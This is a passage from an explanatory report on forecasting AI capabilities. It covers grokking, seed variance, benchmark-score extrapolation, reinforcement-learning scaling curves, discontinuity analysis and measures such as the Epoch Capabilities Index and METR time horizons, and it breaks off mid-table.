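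Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. Theirs learned addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 = 7. To add a and b, the trained network does the following:

1. It turns a and b into points on a circle, using the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
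2. It combines these with the rules of trigonometry to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of k and adds the results. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could track how it developed. They measured the loss with only the five useful frequencies left in the network, and again with only those five removed. Both losses changed smoothly long before accuracy on new problems jumped, at around 10,000 passes through the training data.

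"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" divides a network's training into three stages. The network first memorised the training problems. It then gradually built the general method while the memorised answers remained in place. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only during this last stage, after the network had learned the general method.

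Grokking is a weaker guide to frontier models than induction heads are, because it depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that with more training data, accuracy on new problems stayed close to accuracy on the training problems. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a network learning addition modulo 113 had memorised its training data by about step 800 and reached 100% accuracy on new problems at step 1,939, a much shorter delay. *Omnigrok* (2022) reproduced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual set-up.

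Measures like those of Nanda and colleagues are also hard to use for forecasting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, points out that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the model saved earlier in training. Someone who doesn't yet know what mechanism a model will learn can't use these measures to predict when it will appear.

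### How sudden changes add up to a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how training loss can fall smoothly even if models learn many things abruptly. It treats knowledge as a large number of separate skills. In this account, a model either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first.

Suppose the frequency with which a text requires skill number k is proportional to 1/k². The tenth skill is then 100 times rarer than the first. If each missing skill costs the same whenever the text requires it, the loss above the irreducible level is the sum of the frequencies of all the skills not yet learned. After n skills, this sum is roughly proportional to 1/n:

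| Skills learned | Reducible loss remaining | Share of the remainder that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.61% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

The loss falls in steps, but they soon become too small to see, so the curve looks like a smooth power law. A benchmark that depends only on skill number 1,001 would go from complete failure to complete success while the remaining loss fell by a thousandth. Induction heads are an exception because so much text contains repeated patterns that learning to use them visibly lowers the overall loss.

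Baherwani and colleagues saw these steps directly in a small transformer trained on an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply each time the network learned which inputs mattered for one more output. When they built the right attention pattern into the network, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

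It is less clear how well the theory describes language models. Michaud and colleagues found only tentative evidence that the frequencies of real skills follow the required pattern. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of skills but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. Individual abilities would then improve less abruptly, though the average loss could look much the same.

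### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can still differ if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting parameters and may also determine the order of the training data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump in ability came from the larger size or from a lucky seed.

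Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into successes and failures, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once enough runs succeeded.

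Suppose the chance that a model acquires an ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 10% chance of first seeing the ability at the smallest size, 27% at the next, 38% at the third and 23% at the largest, and a 2–3% chance of never seeing it. Different laboratories could therefore report sharp jumps at different sizes, even though the underlying chance rises steadily.

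Zhao and colleagues found the same split between successful and failed runs when they measured each answer by the loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. Some of the change with model size was also abrupt. No run succeeded below a minimum size, and some runs did very well once models reached three layers or a width of two attention heads.

The team found a similar pattern with MMLU. Training language models from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to random values and trained the models further on news articles and exam questions. When 10% of the text was exam questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because these models had not learned to answer in the required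 format. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Some of the apparent emergence on MMLU may therefore reflect models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format.

The training losses of the smaller models did not split into two groups, so it is hard to tell from a run's loss that the model has failed to learn an ability.

In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, chance also affected when an ability appeared. Some of the smallest models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became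 more alike again, while those of smaller models did not. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones.

If these results hold at the frontier, chance should affect large runs less than small ones, at least for common skills, but nobody has tested this by training a frontier model dozens of times.

### Which jumps a finer measurement can remove

Finer measurement helps most when a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. A laboratory can measure the probability of each correct token, or use a much larger test, to detect progress in models that would otherwise score zero. Predicting the score on whole answers is still difficult, because small errors in predicted per-token accuracy compound over the length of the answer. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 98% per token and the model reaches 99%, the predicted score for a 100-token answer is 13% and the actual score is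 37%.

Finer scoring does not remove a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found. A laboratory can use a scaling law to predict when a larger model's loss will cross the threshold, but only after finding the threshold. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four difficult benchmarks, so those models alone would not have shown where the threshold was. Thresholds from other laboratories are of limited use because losses on different text are not directly comparable.

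More precise scoring doesn't remove chance differences between runs, but repeated small runs can reveal them. If a small model has a 10% chance of learning an ability, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing it at least once. A success would show that a model of that size can learn the ability, and repeating the test at several sizes would show how quickly the chance of success rises with size. A laboratory still couldn't know whether its one large run would succeed.

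Abrupt changes inside a model are the hardest to forecast. In the Pythia models, even the probability of the correct token gave little sign of the jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring and uses continuous measurements of the models' internals, but still finds abrupt changes.

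## Forecasting benchmark scores before a large run

A scaling law can forecast a large model's loss, but a laboratory also wants to know what the model will be able to do. Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate because all the small models may score close to chance. The usual solution is to forecast the score in two steps:

1. Measure how much probability each small model gives to the benchmark's correct answers. Express this as a loss, fit a scaling law to it, and extrapolate to the compute of the planned run.
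2. Plot the small models' accuracy against the same loss and fit an S-shaped curve. Read off the accuracy at the loss forecast in step 1.

The curve is S-shaped because weak models guess and strong models can't score above 100%. For a benchmark with four options per question, the two formulas might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

loss on correct answers = 0.5 + 1/x^0.1

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(8 × (loss − 0.9)))

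Here x is training compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.50 | 25.6% |
| 10²¹ | 1.29 | 28.1% |
| 10²² | 1.13 | 35.2% |
| 10²³ | 1.00 | 48.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.90 | 62.8% |

Suppose a lab has trained models with up to 10²² FLOP and plans a run of 10²⁴. The last tenfold increase in compute added 7 points to its benchmark score, and extending that trend gives a forecast of 49%. The two-step method gives 63%, because the loss is about to enter the steep part of the curve.

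The steep part of the curve also magnifies errors in the loss forecast. If that forecast is 0.03 too high, the accuracy forecast falls from 63% to 58%. If the laboratory had stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, its models would have scored so close to 25% that it could not have told where the curve begins to rise.

### Llama 3 and the model ladder

Meta used the two-step method in 2024 to forecast Llama 3's score on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate that such forecasts had taken at least 5% of the compute used to train the model being forecast, and they tried to cover more benchmarks with less compute.

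The team trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They then used the ladder to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for these two models together.

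| Benchmark | Questions | Error for the 7B model (points) | Error for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
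| ARC-Easy (science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points. Some of the error on OpenBookQA may be sampling noise, since a score near 50% on its 500 questions has a standard error of more than 2 points.

On the two ARC benchmarks, most of the error came from step 1, where the scaling law predicted too high a loss and therefore too low a score. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on correct answers with the loss on ordinary web text, the ARC errors for the 7-billion-parameter model fell to about 1 point, but the HellaSwag error rose from 1.2 to 3.7 points. A laboratory would have to choose between the two losses before it knew the model's scores.

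One possible warning sign of an unreliable forecast is how much the loss of the largest ladder model fluctuates near the end of training. The team compared this fluctuation with the error of step 2 on ten benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.82. That figure depends heavily on Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Among the other nine benchmarks, the correlation is only about 0.33.

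The ladder also worked fairly well for a model with 32 billion parameters, whose training took over 200 times as much compute as the whole ladder. The errors were larger overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Much smaller ladders did badly. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

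All these forecasts are for an easier form of the test, in which the program compares the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each option. In the more familiar form, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. The ladder models scored at chance on this form, so Bhagia and colleagues had to fit step 2 to the large models. They forecast MMLU to within half a point, but only by using data from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter run and the first quarter of the 13-billion-parameter run, by which time a laboratory has already committed most of the money.

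### Why wrong answers spoil a forecast

A model's multiple-choice score also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong options, which loss on the correct answers doesn't measure. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If nearly all of the 0.6 goes to one wrong option, the model chooses that option and gets the question wrong.

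Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. They tested five families of public models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how strongly the results on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the team rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

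These fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out over thousands of questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer. The average probability of wrong answers is therefore a poor predictor of how many questions a model will get wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. This might work because larger models tend to assign more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

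Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, a single loss that accounts for both right and wrong options. Its true value predicted accuracy better, but they couldn't forecast that value precisely enough. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in step 1 could make the forecast far off. On MMLU, the errors grew from less than 1 point to 9 and 10 points.

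### Going directly from compute to score

Since errors in step 1 carry over into step 2, it might be better to skip the intermediate loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, propose a formula with only two constants:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and C is training compute. If Q is 30% at some level of compute and α is 0.25, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 0.56, so three successive increases raise Q to 51%, 68% and 81%. With 10 and 100 times less compute than at 30%, Q is 12% and 2%. The formula thus produces an S-shaped curve without a second step.

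The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. For the main test, they used runs with 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to those with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute:

| Benchmark | Average error (points) | Relative error |
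|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% |

The average error across all twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues report average errors of 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method.

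Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion, after their single-step forecasts of accuracy missed by more than 30 points on average. But their single-step formula had seven constants to fit to 16 finished models, and on CommonsenseQA the fit was so poor that model size had no effect on the predicted score. The Apple team's formula had only two constants, which makes a bad fit much less likely, and the team had far more models to fit it to.

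The direct method's lead is limited evidence in its favor, because the forecasts extended to only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. By contrast, the two OLMo 2 models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models across a gap that large.

Both methods need small models that can already do some of the task. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, and found that forecasts became unreliable if the fit didn't include enough compute for the benchmark in question. Their formula also assumes that a model with unlimited compute would score 100%, although some benchmarks contain faulty questions. (An appendix adds a lower ceiling.)

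### When equal loss means equal ability

Forecasting would be easier if a model's loss on ordinary text determined its abilities. A lab could then change the network design, forecast the new loss, and expect the model to score the same on benchmarks as any other model with that loss.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on benchmark answers stays roughly the same as long as the training data don't change. They compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one thing at a time. Model size, optimizer settings and the length of text the model could read at once had little or no effect on the relation. Changing how text is divided into tokens had a minor effect, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different network design, hardly mattered.

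The training data did affect the curve. Models trained on filtered educational web pages, general web pages, and The Pile, a mixed collection, followed clearly different curves. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where they compare two network designs by loss alone. They call the finding the perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). It is weaker evidence about scores than the name suggests, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. Two models can have the same loss on the correct answers but spread probability differently over the wrong ones, so their accuracy can differ.

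The correspondence breaks when the data change because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose 90% of a test text is ordinary prose and 10% is mathematics:

| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on mathematics | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on more mathematics | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.86 |
| Trained on less mathematics | 1.80 | 2.40 | 1.86 |

The two models have the same average loss, but the first will probably solve many more mathematics problems.

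Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. With the same compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and the reasoning tasks of BBH. A formula that predicts scores from compute alone can't capture this difference.

One method calculates a model's loss with more weight on the tokens that matter for a particular ability. A program learns these weights from the losses and scores of more than 50 public models, using only 550 examples of text. The forecasts had squared errors on the order of 0.001, which means they were typically off by about 3 points out of 100. The weighted loss still has to be fitted to known benchmark scores, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has tested.

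### How often scores follow a simple trend

Accurate forecasts on a dozen well-chosen benchmarks are weak evidence that scores on other benchmarks can be forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 (39%) closely fit a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss.

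Scores on the other 28 tasks did not improve predictably as loss fell. On some tasks, models with a lower loss scored worse. On others, scores rose and then fell, fluctuated, or showed no trend. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then improved rapidly.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one kind of formula in one set of experiments, not the share of abilities that anyone can forecast. Some of the tasks that improve late and rapidly follow an S-shaped curve, which is the kind of curve the two-step method uses. These tasks remain hard to forecast until some of the small models reach the steep part of the curve. Results on noisy tasks might also become more regular with more questions or better scoring.

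The same task can also behave differently in two experiments, which is more worrying for forecasters. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both the earlier study and DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained to compare datasets. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The two studies differed in network design and question wording, and one offered fewer answer options. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend, but only because their losses were too similar. A trend was visible in the earlier study, which had a wider range of models.

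Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. For CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, one training dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on general web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A laboratory therefore can't use a formula from a published study without checking that the trend holds for its own models and its own version of the test.

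### Seeing an ability before it is reliable

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability shows that such a method can work under good conditions, even using only models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The company measured how often these smaller models solved problems from HumanEval, then fitted a formula much like Apple's, with the average logarithm of the pass rate in place of the logarithm of accuracy. It recorded its forecast before GPT-4's training ended.

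OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the small models solved them too rarely to measure. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This was an achievement over a thousandfold gap in compute, but it was not a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, because it left out the hardest problems and averaged the logarithms of pass rates instead of the pass rates themselves. A model that always solves half the problems and solves the other half 1% of the time has an average pass rate of about 50%. Its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of only 10%, because logarithms give much more weight to the problems it rarely solves.

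OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a decision without being swayed by its outcome, had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to see progress on problems that a small model almost never solves. The tester runs the model on each problem many times and estimates its success rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about a million to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

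A million attempts at a problem can be practical if the model is small and its answers are short. A 1-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so a million answers take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is under 2% of the compute needed to train the model on 20 billion tokens. But a million answers to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval would take almost three times as much compute as the training did.

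Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula that uses training compute and the number of attempts to predict the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A forecaster can therefore use many attempts by a weak model to help predict how a stronger model will do in a few. On HumanEval, they fitted the formula to results with up to 32 attempts per problem, then forecast results for larger models and more attempts with an average error of 2.8 points.

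Repeated sampling works only if a program can check the answers, and it doesn't work on multiple-choice questions because a model can guess correctly. In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed instead fine-tuning the small models on examples of the task before testing them. Fine-tuning can make an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By varying the number of examples, researchers can measure how the model size at which the ability appears changes, and estimate the size at which it would appear without fine-tuning. This requires suitable examples, so researchers can use it only for abilities that someone has already thought of.

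Outsiders can also make forecasts without training any models. Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 how to do this using the published scores of many public models. As Ge and colleagues describe the method, it starts with a large table of models' benchmark scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on similar ones, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can summarise each model's scores in a few numbers, each representing a broad ability. The forecaster then relates these numbers to training compute and to the benchmark of interest.

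This uses a much wider range of compute than most researchers could afford. But the summary can include only abilities that the chosen benchmarks measure, and evaluating many models on many benchmarks also costs money. The models also differ in training data, which the experiments above show can change scores at the same compute.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

All these formulas describe pretrained models, so a laboratory needs a separate forecast for reinforcement learning.

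Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They found that the pass rate followed a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the pass rate rises.

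In their largest experiment, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the next 50,000. The results closely followed the forecast. For most other runs, they fitted the first 8,000 hours and forecast up to 16,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, the first 16,000 hours were enough to predict the pass rate up to 45,000. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 hours of each run because including them made the fit less stable.

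Forecasting a run's final score from its first half can be easy, because most of the gain may already have happened. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its possible gain in the first 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It reaches 52.0% after 8,000 hours and 55.6% after 16,000, so a forecast of no improvement after 8,000 hours would be off by less than 4 points. In the real experiments, three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about 2 points for the ceiling.

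The curve is more useful for choosing between methods, since the method that scores higher early in training may have a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches of problems gave faster progress at first, but large batches overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 also slowed learning at first but raised the final pass rate. In their starting recipe, using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

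The forecasts were for the pass rate on 1,000 problems of the same kind as those in training, which the team held back from the training set. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, improved along with this pass rate. With small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising.

There is also no formula yet for predicting a large model's reinforcement-learning results from a small model's. Khatri and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model and left such a formula to future work. The larger Scout model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so the smaller model's curve would have predicted Scout's results poorly.

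*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the levelling-off curve against a simpler formula in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Both fitted the observed part of the runs almost perfectly. The reason is that most runs end long before the pass rate levels off. In the example above, the simpler formula, drawn through the results at 4,000 and 8,000 hours, gives these forecasts:

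| GPU-hours | Levelling-off curve | Same gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 8,000 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 16,000 | 55.6% | 57.3% |
| 128,000 | 59.4% | 73.3% |

The two forecasts differ by less than 2 points after one more doubling, but by 14 points after four. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for the average over all tasks, but less consistent for programming and planning, where training was noisier. This agrees with the tests by Zhao and colleagues, in which language models forecast reinforcement-learning curves less accurately than loss curves.

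Forecasts for reinforcement learning extrapolate much less far than those for pretraining. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with 1/10,000 of its compute, while the best-tested forecasts for reinforcement learning start from a third or a half of the same run. A laboratory can use these forecasts to decide whether to continue a run, but with most of them it must use a large part of the run's compute before it can predict the result.

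### Why long agent tasks are harder still

Forecasts are weakest for agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Khatri and colleagues studied single answers to mathematics and programming problems and left agent tasks for future work.

The two-step method has no obvious first step for tasks like repairing a program. A tester can measure the probability of the one correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a faulty program can have many good repairs, and an agent may reach each of them by many routes. Krajewski and colleagues point out that even for short programming problems, it is unclear which loss should replace the loss on the correct answer.

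Success also depends on whether the agent notices its mistakes. If a task has 200 steps and any unrepaired error is fatal, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs none of its errors succeeds 13% of the time. If it repairs half of them, it succeeds 37% of the time. Testing a small model that rarely notices its errors reveals little about how often a large one will. Success also depends on the agent's tools and time limit, both of which the developer can change after training.

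Repeated sampling takes too much compute when each attempt is long. An attempt that takes a million tokens instead of a thousand needs at least 1,000 times as much compute. For the 1-billion-parameter model above, measuring a success rate of 1 in 10,000 on a single task of this length would take about 17 times the compute used to train the model. Agent benchmarks also tend to have few tasks because each attempt takes so much compute. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is more than the average error of the forecasts for multiple-choice tests.

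## Whether frontier progress has been gradual or abrupt

Forecasts made before a run are weakest for agents, but once models are released, anyone can compare them with their predecessors. To decide whether a new model is a jump, it helps to ask how long the old trend would have taken to get that far. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies meant to inform expectations about AI, measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress:

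size in years = (new value − value the old trend predicts for that date) / yearly gain of the old trend

If a record has risen by 2 points a year and a new entry lands 10 points above the trend, the discontinuity is equal to 5 years of progress at the earlier rate.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 technological trends. It found ten clear jumps equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and five more equal to 10 to 100 years. The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten. The power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps. That share is an upper limit for ordinary trends, because AI Impacts picked trends where it suspected a jump. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial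 jumps.

The measured size of a jump depends on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially or linearly. If they had been following a curve that steepens towards a limit, which fits the data better, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Grace also found that discontinuities tend to come with a lasting change in growth rate. Of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity.

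Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have long disagreed about whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt. Christiano expects progress to become very fast but stay mostly continuous. Many companies compete to improve anything useful, so he thinks a somewhat worse version of each powerful system will come first and already have large effects on the economy. Yudkowsky expects some decisive abilities to arrive with little warning. He points to human evolution, where a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's led to science and technology, which chimpanzees don't have at all. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for those abilities, whereas AI companies work on them directly.

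### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't settle this, because models soon get almost everything right on an old test and may get almost everything wrong on a new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were scored on both benchmarks. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

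In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI drew one line through 10 record-setting models without this training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another through 13 record-setting reasoning models. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

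Extending the first line shows how far reasoning models have pulled ahead of the old trend:

| Model | Release | ECI | Old trend on that date | Years ahead of old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 140.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 2.9 |

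No record-setting model increased the lead by more than about eight months. Most AI Impacts discontinuities were at least ten times that size. The lead is now almost three years because the steeper slope has lasted. (Each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, or half a year of the old trend.)

### A jump, a bend or a different kind of test

On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of earlier progress. By June 2026 the gap was 18 points, and roughly three quarters of it came from the reasoning line's steeper slope.

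Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares this description with seven others, including a single straight line and curves that steepen continuously. The researchers fitted each one to the early data, used it to predict the following months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. On three of the four capability measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two separate lines did best overall, with a one-off jump between them and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the acceleration is over.

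The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with the slope rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. Progress may still have sped up only once reasoning models existed, because a fit that forces two lines to meet has to put the bend before the jump. The two lines in the later analysis cross in February 2024 when extended backwards.

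The fourth measure in the April 2026 study, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. But the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. They also test some of the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

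Progress on other work may have been slower. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The bend is probably real for tasks with checkable answers, but its size on other tasks is unknown.

### How long a task a model can finish

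METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in hours of human work. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
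2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and reads off the length at which it is 50%.

GPT-5, for instance, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The figure also doesn't mean GPT-5 had an even chance on every two-hour task. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

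Time horizons have grown exponentially, but estimates of the rate vary:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, all models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
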